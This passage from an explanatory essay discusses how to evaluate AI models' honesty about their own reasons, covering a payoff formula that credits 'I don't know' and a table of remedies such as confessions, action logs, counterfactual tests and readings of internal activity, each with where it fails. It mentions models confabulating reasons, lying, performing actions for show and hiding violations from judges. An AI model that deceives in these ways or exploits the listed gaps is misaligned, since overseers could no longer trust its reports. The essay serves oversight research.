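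The methods described here give little or no specific credit for admitting ignorance. In the experiment by Cheah and colleagues, "I don't know" gets the same reward as any other explanation that omits the inserted word, 1 if the word didn't matter and 0 if it did. Confessions include a section for uncertainties, which the reward covers. But when Barak and colleagues sorted confessions into categories, they never counted "explicitly unsure" as the right answer, whether or not the model had misbehaved.

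An evaluation could reward ignorance more sensibly by giving 1 point for a reason that a counterfactual test confirms, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *k* points for a reason that the test contradicts. If the model's reason has a probability *q* of being right, giving it earns q − k(1 − q) on average, so it pays to give a reason only when

q > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should give a reason only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With no penalty, it should always guess. OpenAI describes roughly this situation in some existing datasets, where a confident guess scores higher than admitting uncertainty.

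A true reason has to earn a higher score than "I don't know." If both earned a full point, an assistant that could tell the sponsor had swayed its choice would gain nothing by saying so. Developers would also have to keep readers' ratings from outweighing the evaluation, since people may well prefer an assistant that always has an answer.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it checks | What it costs | Where it fails |
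|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness training | Whether an explanation mentions a factor that changed the answer | Many paired runs for each model, and possibly some accuracy | Factors nobody thought to vary, and false stories about how a factor mattered |
| Training on known preferences | Whether reported weights match the weights behind many choices | Thousands of choices to estimate the weights | Individual decisions, and choices that don't come down to weighing features |
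| Confessions | Whether the model admits to breaking an instruction | An extra report and a second reward model | Influences that break no instruction, and violations the judge can't recognise |
| Action logs | Whether an agent did what it says it did | Storage, and access for whoever checks | The agent's reasons, and actions performed for show |
| Outside counterfactual tests | Whether a factor changes the system's decisions | Dozens to thousands of runs, and access to hidden instructions | Unsuspected factors, and systems that change after the test |
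| Readings of internal activity | Whether the model represents its statement as false | Access to the model's internals | Confabulation, and many lies learned in training |
| Credit for "I don't know" | Whether the model gives reasons only when they are likely to be right | A separate test of the reasons it gives | Ignorance as an excuse, if it earns as much as the truth |

A shop could already measure how often the sponsorship line changes the assistant's choice and print the result under each sponsored recommendation: "In our tests, our agreement with this brand changed the assistant's choice in 50 of 100 similar requests." The student still wouldn't know whether hers was one of the 50, but an auditor could repeat the test, and the statement's accuracy wouldn't depend on what the assistant can report about itself. The shop might lose sales by publishing this number, so it would probably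 need pressure from a regulator or a competitor to do so.
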